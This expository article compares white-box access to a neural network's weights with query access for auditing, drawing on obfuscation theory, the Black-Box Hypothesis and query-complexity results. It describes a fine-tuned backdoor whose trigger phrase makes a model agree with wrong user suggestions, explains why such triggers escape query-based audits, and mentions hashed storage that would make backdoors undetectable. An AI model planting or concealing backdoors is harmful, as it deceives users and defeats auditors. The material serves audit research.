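# What access to a neural network's weights reveals beyond queries: information and computation

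## Kinds of access and two kinds of advantage

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a sentence or an image, and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set by training. Two copies of a network with the same weights compute the same function. Someone who has the weights can run the network and also look at how it works. Someone with query access can only send inputs and read the outputs. Most chatbot users have only query access, and so do outside auditors of commercial AI systems in many cases, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Some questions about a network can't be answered with any number of queries. Others could be answered in principle, but the queries could take longer than the age of the universe.

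Someone who holds a network's weights can record its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input. They can also compute gradients. A gradient lists how quickly a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a certain answer, changes with each weight or each number in the input. Training uses gradients to improve the weights, and an inspector can use them to search for inputs that produce a given output. The holder can also fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its weights and behaviour.

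Much of the research on inspecting networks concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or pattern. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. On a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changed the target answer so that the model agreed with the user. When the phrase is present, a model with a working backdoor endorses the user's wrong suggestion nearly every time. It still gets about 88% of ordinary test questions right, the same as before, and nothing in its ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase.

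### Levels of access

Software testers have long sorted inspectors by how much of a system they can see, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, carried the scheme over to AI. Black-box access lets an inspector design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access, which includes weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between, in which the inspector sees some internal information, for example a few activations or the probabilities from which a model samples its text. Casper and colleagues also define "de facto" white-box access, for an inspector who can run any process on the network through an interface but cannot carry away a copy of the weights. They list which techniques each level permits:

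| Access | What the inspector gets | Techniques it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, search without gradients, attacks transferred from another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as sampling probabilities | Search guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the network, through an interface | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
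| White-box | The weights themselves | Copying the weights |

The difference between the last two rows matters a great deal to a company worried about theft. It hardly affects what an inspector can learn, because a process on the company's server can compute any fact that a copy of the weights would reveal. Access to training data, source code and documentation, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, provides a separate kind of evidence that the weights do not necessarily contain.

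Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the holder of the weights to someone who may also inspect every component. In *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, the black-box attacker gets an oracle that returns θ(x) for any input x, while the white-box attacker gets θ itself. Anyone with θ can compute θ(x), so the weights reveal everything about the network that queries reveal. Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, proved a related but less obvious result about two formal languages for asking questions about a network. The black-box language can refer only to the input-output function, while the white-box language treats the network as a graph and computes sums over its weights. For networks with a fixed number of layers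 and piecewise linear arithmetic, the white-box language can express the black-box language's questions about linear constraints.

The word "grey-box" has no settled meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having a system's logs, prompts and tool-call records but none of the model's internals, which is close to the opposite of what Casper and colleagues mean. Even writers who agree on the general scheme disagree about where grey-box access begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, as grey-box information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access.

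Black-box access varies in how much a query returns. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) separates classifiers that return a probability for every label from the stricter case in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the service then draws one at random, so the user ordinarily sees only the text. Some services also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists commercial interfaces, including OpenAI's and Google's, that document a maximum of 20 alternatives per position. In tests reported in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned usable values for the first piece of text, but with the other closed models the request was rejected or no values were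 returned.

Casper and colleagues count such probabilities as grey-box information. For questions of principle, though, it helps to assume that a query returns the exact probability of every possible continuation, since these probabilities are the network's output in the mathematical sense. If an inspector can't establish a fact from these probabilities, an inspector who sees only text can't establish it either.

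### Semantic properties and the two advantages

Computer scientists call a property of a program semantic if it depends only on the program's input-output behaviour, and the same definition works for networks. Two networks with the same behaviour therefore share all their semantic properties. Whether a model names the capital of Peru correctly is a semantic property. Behaviour here covers all possible inputs, so whether some phrase makes the model agree with wrong suggestions is also semantic, even if nobody has ever typed that phrase. The number of layers is not semantic, since a network with more layers can compute the same function.

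The weights can then help an inspector in two ways. They give an informational advantage if they establish a fact that no number of queries could establish, even with unlimited computing. They give a computational advantage if queries could establish the fact in principle, but the weights do so with fewer queries or less computing. The two are easy to confuse in arguments about auditing because an auditor who has a deadline and no access to the weights may fail to establish the fact in either case. Reducing the computing each query needs or improving the search algorithm shrinks a computational advantage but does not change an informational one.

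### Why unlimited queries would settle all behaviour

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens, the longest input it can take. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that the number of possible inputs is therefore finite. There are T sequences of one token, T² of two, and so on up to T^K. One could write down the model's entire behaviour as a table, with a row for every possible input giving the probability of each possible next token. Longer texts need no further rows, because the model adds each token it draws to the input, drops the oldest token once the window is full, and continues from the row for the new sequence.

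Zekri and colleagues built such a table for a toy network with a vocabulary of 0 and 1 and a window of three tokens. The table covers 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences, and they filled it in by prompting the network. For GPT-3, a large model from 2020, they estimated that the table would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries. Newer models have longer windows. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a small open model that accepts about 8,000 tokens. Khilar reports a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens for a model of the same family. With that vocabulary, the number of possible inputs has around 38,000 digits.

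These numbers are huge but finite. If queries return exact probabilities, an inspector with unlimited queries and computing power can therefore fill in the whole table. Semantic properties depend only on the table, so the inspector can then determine all of them, including whether the network has a backdoor. Programs in general can accept infinitely many inputs and may never halt, so no algorithm can decide a nontrivial semantic property (one that some programs have and others lack) for every program, even given the source code.

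On questions about a language model's behaviour, access to its weights can therefore have only a computational advantage over queries, and any informational advantage must concern something else. The computational advantage may still be enormous. A few hundred million weights can describe a table with 10^38,000 rows, and reading the weights may be far quicker than reading the table. Casper and colleagues write that guarantees about a black-box system from finitely many queries are in general impossible "without additional assumptions". Assuming a finite table with exact answers makes a guarantee possible in principle, but it would require more queries than anyone could make, so their claim holds in practice.

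### Two qualifications

Real queries rarely return exact probabilities. If the inspector sees only sampled text, they have to estimate each probability from repeated draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, says that after n draws the estimate is off by more than t with a probability of at most 2exp(−2nt²). About 18,400 draws are enough to estimate one probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many. With enough draws, an inspector can tell, to any desired confidence, whether a probability is above a threshold if its true value is some distance from that threshold. For example, they can tell whether an answer comes up more than half the time when its true rate is 60%. But they may not be able to tell whether two probabilities are exactly equal after any finite number of draws.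 Log-probabilities help less than one might expect because, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out, the values that real services return are not deterministic.

The other qualification, which matters more in practice, is that the argument from the table assumes the inspector can ask about every row. With a fixed number of queries, the transcript (the list of inputs sent and outputs received) may not be enough to answer a question that the weights settle. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyzes a backdoored network that misbehaves on a randomly chosen set of inputs and matches a safe network on all others. Each input has probability ε of belonging to the set. The inspector may choose each query based on earlier answers, but until a query hits the set, those answers give no hint of where it lies, so the next query still has only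 probability ε of hitting it. The probability that at least one of m queries hits the set is therefore at most mε. If ε is one in a billion, a million queries have at most a one in a thousand chance of hitting it.

When all the queries miss, the transcript is the same as the one a safe network would have produced, so no computation on it can distinguish the two networks. Their weights differ, and someone who has the weights could tell which network it is, at worst by running it on every input. The weights therefore contain information that the transcript lacks, but by the definitions above the advantage is still computational, because more queries would supply that information.

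### What a search by queries costs

The number of queries needed to close such a gap depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it occurs on a fraction p of random inputs, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln 20 / p, or about 3/p. For p = 0.001, Srivastava gets 2,996 samples. A behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs takes about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After one million samples, an inspector still has a 37% chance of having seen nothing. Three million clean samples support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million, but they cannot show that it is zero. For a backdoor, the rate on random inputs is the wrong thing to measure, because the person who planted it knows the trigger and can use it every time.

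A deliberate trigger can also be far rarer than one in a million. The tokeniser of Khilar's model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. With 49,152 possible tokens at each position, there are 49,152⁴, or about 5.8 × 10^18, candidates of that length. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 185,000 years.

That figure only roughly indicates how hard the search is. Khilar thinks it plausible that near-variants of a trigger also work, and a phrase made of ordinary words is easier to guess than four arbitrary tokens. But the inspector does not know that the trigger has four tokens, or that there is one at all. In Khilar's example, a query must also include a wrong suggestion from the user, because otherwise the model has nothing to agree with and even the right phrase produces no visible misbehaviour.

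So queries can in principle reveal whether a network has a backdoor, but blind querying will almost never do so in practice. Examining the weights may be a faster way to find out, though nothing so far guarantees that it is, because a short description can be very hard to read. Casper and colleagues also describe white-box attacks as more efficient, which appears to be a computational claim. They add that studying a network's internals gives stronger assurance about its knowledge and abilities, and that fine-tuning can bring out dormant harmful abilities. It is less obvious whether these last two claims are informational or computational.

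## The cryptographic test for learning nothing beyond queries

Cryptographers have a precise way to say that someone who holds a program's code learns nothing more than someone who can only run it. It comes from work on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but its code is unintelligible. For example, a company with a secret method for factoring large numbers might want to sell a program that uses the method without revealing it to buyers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, call the ideal result a "virtual black box". Someone with the rewritten code can efficiently compute only what they could also efficiently compute by running the program on inputs of their choice. "Efficiently" means in time that grows at most polynomially with the program's size, for example as its square or cube. The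 definition dates from a 2001 conference version of the paper.

### The definition, part by part

The definition is easiest to state for Boolean circuits, which combine a fixed number of input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. A neural network with finite-precision weights and inputs of limited length can be written as such a circuit.

Let C be a circuit, |C| its size, and O(C) the circuit that an obfuscator O produces from it. O(C) must compute the same function as C, and its size must be at most polynomial in |C|. It must also have the virtual black-box property: for every efficient algorithm A there is an efficient algorithm S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C,

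|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

A is the inspector. It receives the obfuscated code, can analyze it in any way, and outputs a single bit, which can be read as the answer to a yes/no question about the program. S is the simulator. The superscript C means that S can query C on inputs of its choice but never sees any code. The term 1^|C| is a string of |C| ones. It gives S the size of the circuit and, because running time is measured relative to input length, also allows S time polynomial in that size. The probabilities are over the random choices of O, A and S. A negligible function eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse polynomial, so polynomially many repetitions would not expose the difference between A and S.

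The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. S may depend on A, so the simulator's designer can know exactly how the inspector works. But the same S must work for every circuit, so the designer can't build one circuit's secret into it.

A is restricted to one bit of output because otherwise it could simply output the code it was given, which is a working program for C's function. S would have to write such a program using only queries, which it can't do for a function that is hard to learn from queries. Every obfuscator would then fail on such functions, even if its code were otherwise impossible to understand. Barak and colleagues therefore use the weakest version of the requirement, and prove that no efficient obfuscator meets even this version for all circuits, because some functions have a secret that can be extracted from any program for them but not from queries. A weaker notion,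 indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits with the same size and behaviour.

Since A can be any efficient algorithm, the definition covers every efficient white-box technique, including searching with gradients, training a classifier on activations, fine-tuning the network and reading its weights directly. If a network's weights passed the test, an auditor with only queries could match any yes/no conclusion that an auditor with the weights could reach efficiently.

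### Why the simulator has to be efficient

The test would be much weaker if S had unlimited time. For a circuit with n input bits, S could query all 2^n inputs and read every semantic property from the complete table of outputs, as with the table of a language model.

An unlimited S could also match inspectors that compute something other than behaviour, provided the obfuscator removes the differences between programs for the same function. For example, O could replace C with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. S would fill in the table, find that circuit by exhaustive search and run A on it. The two probabilities in the formula would then be equal for every circuit. Obfuscation is therefore impossible in general only because S is limited. When an inspector of the code beats every efficient simulator on a semantic property, its advantage is computational.

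The time limit on S limits its queries too, since each query takes at least one step. Cryptographers have also studied a version in which S has unlimited computation but can make only polynomially many queries. Consider a circuit that encrypts its input with a secret key. A few pairs of inputs and outputs are usually enough to determine the key, but with a good cipher, finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. A simulator with unlimited computation would succeed here, because it could work out the key from a few queries. With other functions, even unlimited computation would fail, because the few queries don't return enough information.

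The limit on the size of O(C) also matters. Barak and colleagues point out that if O(C) could be exponentially large, and S could take time polynomial in that size, the full table of outputs would count as a valid obfuscation. Holding the table gives no advantage over having time to fill it in with queries. Code can give an advantage on behaviour only if it is much shorter than the table, as a language model's weights are.

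### A password check written in two ways

Suppose a program accepts one randomly chosen 128-bit password and rejects everything else. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible passwords, so an inspector who made a billion queries a second for a year would have about a one in 10^22 chance of finding the right one. Barak and colleagues use a similar program, which outputs a secret string on one secret input and zeros on all others, as a very simple example of a function that queries cannot learn.

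The plain version of the program stores the password and compares it with the input. A can read the password and output its first bit, so its probability of outputting 1 is 1 if that bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Except with negligible probability, the program rejects every query S makes, so S behaves almost identically in the two cases. Its probability of outputting 1 can't be close to both 1 and 0, so the plain program fails the test.

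The hashed version stores h(password), where h is a one-way function, and checks an input x by comparing h(x) with the stored value. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm given its output on a random input can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though cryptographers have strong candidates. If h has a 256-bit output and behaves like a random function, the chance that some other 128-bit string has the same hash as the password is about 2^−128, so the two programs almost certainly accept the same input. Anyone who opens the plain program can read the password, which is a semantic property, but opening the hashed program gives little advantage over guessing at the prompt.

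The definition requires more than "little better off." A one-way function can reveal half of its input. If g is one-way, so is the function that copies the first half of the password unchanged and applies g to the other half. Even a hash that reveals no part of the password fails the strict test, because A can output the first bit of the stored hash, which depends on the password and which S cannot predict.

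The usual fix is a salt, a random string r that the obfuscator picks afresh each time it runs. The program stores r together with h(r, password). The first bit of the stored hash is then random on each run, so S can match A by flipping a coin. If h behaves like a random function, S can match every possible A. It makes up a random salt and a random hash value, and runs A on this fake program. Whenever A computes the hash of a candidate password with the salt, S sends the candidate to the real program. S gives A the stored value as the hash if the real program accepts the candidate, and a random value if it doesn't. To A, the fake is indistinguishable from a real hashed program. Since S built the fake without knowing the password, A's output can't contain anything about the password that S couldn't have learned from queries.

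The argument holds even if the password is easy to guess. If the password is "123456", someone inspecting the hashed program can find it by trying common passwords, but so can someone who can only query the program.

A backdoored network resembles the password check, with the trigger in place of the password. Its behaviour doesn't show whether its weights store the trigger more like the plain program or more like the hashed one. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning favours hashed storage, but a saboteur who knows some cryptography could aim for it, which is the idea behind undetectable backdoors.

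### The Black-Box Hypothesis

An obfuscator is meant to make code useless to the reader. A separate question is whether the code of an arbitrary program helps answer questions about its behaviour at all. In 1951, Henry Rice proved that every nontrivial semantic property is undecidable for programs that may never halt, a result now called Rice's theorem. The theorem would fail without the restriction to semantic properties. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. This property concerns how the program works, and anyone can check it by running the program for seven steps.

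Rice's theorem does not apply to circuits, because a circuit has a finite table of inputs and outputs. The analogous claim about efficient algorithms, that no nontrivial semantic property of circuits can be decided efficiently, is false. For example, whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0 is a nontrivial semantic property, and running the circuit once decides it. But someone without the code can decide it with a single query, so the code gives no advantage here.

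This led Barak and colleagues to a conjecture that *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) calls the Black-Box Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, if an efficient randomised algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's description, then another can decide it from queries and the circuit's size alone, and is right with probability above 2/3 on every circuit. (Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as one likes.) If the hypothesis is true, access to an arbitrary circuit's code never makes it feasible to decide a semantic property that is infeasible to decide from queries and size.

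The hypothesis would follow if every circuit C had a virtual black-box obfuscation O(C). Any algorithm A that decides a semantic property from code would give the right answer on O(C), because O(C) behaves the same as C. By definition, some simulator S would then give nearly the same answers using only queries to C. General obfuscators of this kind don't exist, so this argument fails, but the hypothesis could still be true.

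The algorithm in the Black-Box Hypothesis has to work for every circuit, so the plain password program does not refute the hypothesis, even though one can read the first bit of the password from the code and can't get it from queries. A method that looks for a stored password gives the wrong answer, or none, on the hashed program. An efficient algorithm that found each bit of the password in any program with this behaviour would recover the password from its hash, so h would not be one-way. An auditor may have a method that works very well on the networks they meet and still have no counterexample to the hypothesis.

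### Why the hypothesis is hard to prove and hard to refute

A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least one input, is in NP because any such input serves as the proof. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would show that P equals NP.

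With queries alone, the problem takes about 2^n steps. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, imagines an adversary who answers 0 to every query until the last possible one, which forces an inspector without randomness to try every input. Randomness helps only by a constant factor. If the circuit outputs 1 on a single random input, q queries find it with probability at most q/2^n, so an inspector must query at least a third of all 2^n inputs to be right two thirds of the time. Impagliazzo and colleagues note that even a quantum computer would need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries.

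If P equals NP, an efficient algorithm can decide satisfiability from the circuit's description. No efficient algorithm can decide it from queries alone, so the Black-Box Hypothesis would be false. Proving the hypothesis would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP, and nobody expects such a proof soon.

Deciding whether some input makes a language model produce a particular harmful sentence is also a satisfiability problem. We can add a few gates to the model's circuit that output 1 if the most probable output is that sentence, then ask whether any input makes the combined circuit output 1. If P were equal to NP, and the resulting algorithm were fast enough to use, anyone with the weights could answer such questions without having to find a trigger by luck.

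A refutation also looks difficult. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that many of the ways the hypothesis could fail would yield a surprisingly good algorithm for satisfiability. Their argument is easiest to follow for the property of outputting 1 on an odd number of inputs. Changing the output on any single input changes the answer, so an inspector with queries has to examine a large share of the table. Suppose an algorithm could efficiently determine this property from the code. Given any circuit C, an earlier construction by Valiant and Vazirani produces a list of n new circuits. If C is unsatisfiable, all of them output 0 everywhere. If C is satisfiable, then with probability at least one half, at least one of them outputs 1 on exactly one input, which is an odd number. Running that algorithm on each circuit in the list would therefore show, with good probability, whether C is satisfiable.

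For other properties, Impagliazzo and colleagues use a second circuit, f. The sensitivity of a property at f, written s, is the number of inputs for which changing f's output would change whether f has the property. They combine f with a circuit from the list so that f's output flips wherever that circuit outputs 1. If C is unsatisfiable, no outputs flip. If the circuit from the list outputs 1 on exactly one input, one output of f flips, and a random shift makes its location random. If the flip lands on one of the s sensitive inputs, it changes whether the combined circuit has the property, which shows that C is satisfiable. The probability of this is at least about s/2^(n+1) per attempt, and the paper uses a known amplification technique when it is small.

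The resulting theorem assumes a property that can be decided efficiently from code and has exponentially high sensitivity at some f with a subexponential-size circuit. Given such a property, subexponential-size circuits could solve satisfiability for n-input circuits of subexponential size. That would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time even for simple formulas. Williams reports that most researchers believe this conjecture.

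The theorem does not cover every way the Black-Box Hypothesis could fail, since a property might be hard to decide using queries without having a small sensitive circuit. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when satisfiability is easy, but prove only part of this.

The result is strongest for symmetric properties, which depend only on how many inputs produce a 1. If an efficient method could decide even one nontrivial symmetric property from a circuit's code, polynomial-size circuits could solve satisfiability. An auditor might want to know exactly how many inputs make a network misbehave, or whether the number is above some exact limit. If satisfiability is as hard as most researchers think, no efficient method can answer such a question from the code of an arbitrary circuit. An approximate answer is much easier to get for a common behaviour, because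 the auditor can estimate its rate from random samples, with or without the code.

Barak and colleagues refuted a promise version of the hypothesis, in which the algorithm has to be right only on circuits from a specified set, assuming that one-way functions exist. Their counterexample uses the functions that defeat obfuscators, since any program for one of these functions reveals a bit that looks random to an efficient inspector limited to queries. So for some restricted families of circuits, having the code gives a very large computational advantage in deciding a semantic property. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) called the original hypothesis "a major open problem", and no proof or refutation seems to have appeared since.

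### Analysts too weak to run the code

Chapman and Williams made progress by limiting the analyst, the algorithm that reads the circuit's description. In their simplest case, the analyst is itself a circuit of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers, made of NOT gates and of AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. They prove that such an analyst can't decide any nontrivial semantic property of general circuits. It either gives the same answer for all circuits with a given number of inputs or makes mistakes. The Black-Box Hypothesis therefore holds for these analysts in a rather extreme way.

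The proof relies on the fact that shallow circuits of this size can't compute parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose a shallow analyst did decide some nontrivial semantic property P. One can assume that circuits with constant output 0 lack the property, and that some circuit K has it. Now take any string y and write a new circuit

D_y(x) = K(x) AND parity(y),

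with the bits of y written into it as constants. If the parity of y is 1, D_y behaves exactly like K and has the property. If the parity is 0, D_y always outputs 0 and lacks it. The analyst's verdict on D_y is therefore the parity of y. Only the places where the bits of y appear differ from one D_y to the next, so it takes practically no computing to write the description. The analyst would thus compute parity, which is impossible.

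The same trick works with any function that the circuits can compute and the analysts can't. Chapman and Williams apply it to analysts with two layers of majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. They also apply it to circuits with d layers of AND and OR gates and analysts with d − 1 layers, so one extra layer hides all semantic properties from these analysts. They found it counterintuitive that more powerful circuits are harder to read, since one might expect a more complicated program's code to reveal more.

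These analysts are much weaker than any real auditor. They can't run the circuit on an input of their choice, because running D_y would mean computing the parity of y. Roughly, Chapman and Williams show that the hypothesis is true when the analyst can't evaluate the circuits, and false when the analyst can solve satisfiability for them (provided the analyst is limited to less than exponential size). Neither result covers real auditors, who can evaluate a network from its weights but, as far as anyone knows, can't solve satisfiability for networks in general.

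The gap closes for nondeterministic circuits, which have extra inputs and accept if any setting of those inputs produces a 1. Evaluating such a circuit already requires solving a satisfiability problem, and Chapman and Williams prove that, under mild conditions, the hypothesis is true for exactly those analysts who can't solve such problems. Neural networks are ordinary circuits without these extra inputs, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

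### From circuits to trained networks

There is no reason to expect ordinary training to give a network the virtual black-box property. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on examples, and nothing in the procedure favors weights that hide what the network does. Trained weights are hard to read, but the virtual black-box property is a far stronger condition. It requires that no efficient method of inspecting the weights, including methods nobody has thought of yet, can reveal more than queries would.

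Weights can also fail the test without revealing anything about what the network does. If a developer wrote a random serial number into some weights that have no effect on the output, an inspector could read its first bit, but a simulator with only query access could not. The test only gives a pass or fail, while an auditor needs to know which facts the weights reveal.

The theorems about the Black-Box Hypothesis also concern worst cases. Even if the hypothesis is true, it rules out only methods that work on all circuits, including those that someone built around a one-way function to resist analysis. A method that finds the triggers in 95% of carelessly backdoored networks would be very useful and would not conflict with the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the property that refutes it might be one no auditor cares about. The promise version is closer to an auditor's situation because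 trained networks are a restricted family of circuits. But its refutation relies on specially constructed circuits, so it shows that having the code can help enormously within some family without showing that trained networks are such a family.

The definition's standard of efficiency ignores large practical differences. Suppose that an auditor with the weights of a 100-million-parameter network can settle some question in an hour, while an auditor with only queries must make as many queries as the square of the number of parameters. That is 10^16 queries, which would take about 317 years at a million queries a second. Both auditors are efficient under the definition, so the weights count as no advantage, even though only the auditor with the weights could finish a real audit.

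The same coarseness affects problems that take exponential time for everyone. Williams describes algorithms that decide satisfiability for restricted kinds of formulas in 2^(cn) steps, with c below 1, whereas an inspector limited to queries needs about 2^n. If c were 0.9 and n were 64, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need about 7 years instead of 585. Neither method is efficient in the theoretical sense, but a larger machine could make the faster one practical. For general circuits, Williams proved that even a satisfiability algorithm that beats 2^n by just more than every polynomial factor would settle a long-standing open question about the limits of small circuits.

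Experiments can't quite show that the weights give an advantage in the cryptographic sense. That would require showing that every efficient simulator fails, and an experiment can only compare the inspectors and query strategies that somebody has tried. If a team with the weights finds a backdoor and a team with only queries doesn't, a better query strategy might still have found it. The terms "polynomial" and "negligible" also describe what happens as programs grow, so they strictly apply only to families of networks of increasing size. For a single network, it is more useful to compare actual numbers of queries and hours of computing.

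Access to code speeds up the inspection of some simple programs but not others. Impagliazzo and colleagues consider read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that check each input bit at most once along any path. Someone with the flowchart can tell in polynomial time whether the program ever outputs 1 by following the arrows from the start, while someone with only queries may need exponentially many. They also consider formulas built from AND and OR in which each of the n inputs appears only once. For these, about n² queries are enough to reconstruct a formula with the same behaviour. An inspector with queries can then examine the reconstruction, so the original code offers no efficiency advantage, in the theoretical sense, on any semantic property. Whether a neural network is more like the flowchart or the formula depends on how much of its function a feasible number of queries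 can recover.

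## How much of a network queries can recover

An inspector with query access needs both enough queries and enough computation to draw conclusions from the answers. The answers may be enough to settle a question long before the inspector can work out what they imply. Komargodski, Naor and Yogev (2017), in *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems*, use four models of access to separate these two requirements. They mostly study search problems, in which the solver has to find inputs with some property.

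| Model | What the solver gets | Solver's computing | Length of the function's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| White-box | The code | Limited | Limited |
| Succinct black-box | Answers to queries | Unlimited | Limited |
| Efficient succinct black-box | Answers to queries | Limited | Limited |

In the black-box model, the function can be arbitrary, with no description shorter than its full table of outputs. The two succinct models assume that the function has a short description, such as a network's weights, which the solver never sees. In the succinct black-box model, Komargodski and colleagues measure the number of queries against the length of that description and ignore computation. The efficient version limits both queries and computation, as the cryptographic definition does for the simulator.

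### When a solution must exist

Some search problems have a solution for every function. For example, a function that turns 100-bit strings into 99-bit strings must give the same output for at least two inputs, because there are more inputs than outputs. If the function behaves like a random one, finding such a pair by trying random inputs takes around 2^50 queries.

Komargodski and colleagues prove that a solver with unlimited computing needs far fewer queries if the function has a short description. If the description has s bits and a solution consists of k inputs, s × k queries are enough. For the pair of inputs above and a 10,000-bit description, that is 20,000 queries.

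The solver lists all of the roughly 2^s possible descriptions, one of which describes the real function. They then define a function f* whose output on each input is the most common output among the functions on the list. f* may not be on the list, but every function has a solution, so f* has one too. The solver finds it without making any queries, then queries the real function on the k inputs in that solution. If all the answers match f*, the same inputs also solve the problem for the real function.

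If a real answer differs from f*'s, the solver crosses off every description that disagrees with the real answer. The real answer is no more common on the list than f*'s answer, so this removes at least half the descriptions. After at most s rounds, only the real function is left. A solver who doesn't know s can try s = 1, 2, 4 and so on, which raises the total to at most 4sk queries.

This result is only about queries. Nobody could list 2^10,000 descriptions, so the solver has enough information but no practical way to use it.

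### Why a hidden input is different

The argument fails if a solution might not exist. Consider the functions that, like the password check, output 1 on a single secret input and 0 everywhere else. On any given input, all but one of these functions output 0, so f* outputs 0 everywhere and has no secret input for the solver to test. Each query to the real function rules out only one candidate, so the function's short description doesn't speed up the search.

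Komargodski and colleagues use this example to show that their theorem does not extend to promise problems, where a solution is guaranteed only by the promise that the function is of a special kind. Searching for a backdoor's trigger is a promise problem, because a network may not have a trigger.

Queries work much better if the inspector's copy of the network only needs to be right on most inputs. Suppose the inspector queries m random inputs and chooses any s-bit description of a network that fits all the answers. A description that is wrong on a fraction ε or more of inputs fits all the answers with probability at most e^(−εm). There are about 2^s descriptions, so the chance that at least one this bad fits is at most about 2^s × e^(−εm). For a network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, s is 3.2 million, and about 2.2 billion queries almost guarantee a copy that is right on 99.9% of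 inputs. The copy could still be wrong on every input that contains a rare trigger.

Finding a description that fits is again the step that takes the most computation. Aaronson remarks in *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* that if P equals NP, approximate learning of circuits would take only polynomial time. He also describes an algorithm by Bshouty and colleagues that learns a circuit exactly. The algorithm repeatedly asks an oracle for an input on which at least a third of the remaining candidate circuits are wrong, and it needs few rounds because each answer removes at least a third of them. But this oracle can search over all the target function's inputs at once. It would find a secret password in one step, so needing few rounds does not mean that a few ordinary queries would be enough.

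### When the code does not help, and when it does

Having the code doesn't always make a search feasible. Any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem extends this to larger groups. Any 2^n people include n/2 who all know each other or n/2 who are all strangers. Suppose a short program computes whether two given people know each other, and the task is to find such a group of n/2.

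If the pattern of acquaintances is arbitrary, a solver needs at least on the order of 2^(n/4) queries. If a short program generates the pattern, polynomially many queries are enough for a solver with unlimited computation, by the elimination argument. But Komargodski and colleagues prove that an efficient solver can fail even when given the program, if collision-resistant hash functions exist. These functions shorten their input, and no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs with the same output.

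The construction starts with a small population of 2^(n/4) people that contains no group of n/2 mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers. A random pattern of acquaintances almost always has this property. A hash function assigns each of the 2^n people in a large population to a counterpart in the small one, and two people know each other if their counterparts do. Any group of n/2 mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers in the large population must include two people with the same counterpart, because otherwise their counterparts would form such a group in the small population, which has none. Finding such a group therefore also reveals two inputs with the same hash.

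Komargodski and colleagues also construct a problem that is easy with the code and hard without it. Roughly, the solver has to prove that they have a short program that agrees with the function at a certain point, which depends on the program. Anyone with the function's code can use that code as the program. For a random function, no short program works, and the solver needs exponentially many queries. (They adjust the problem so that a solution always exists.)

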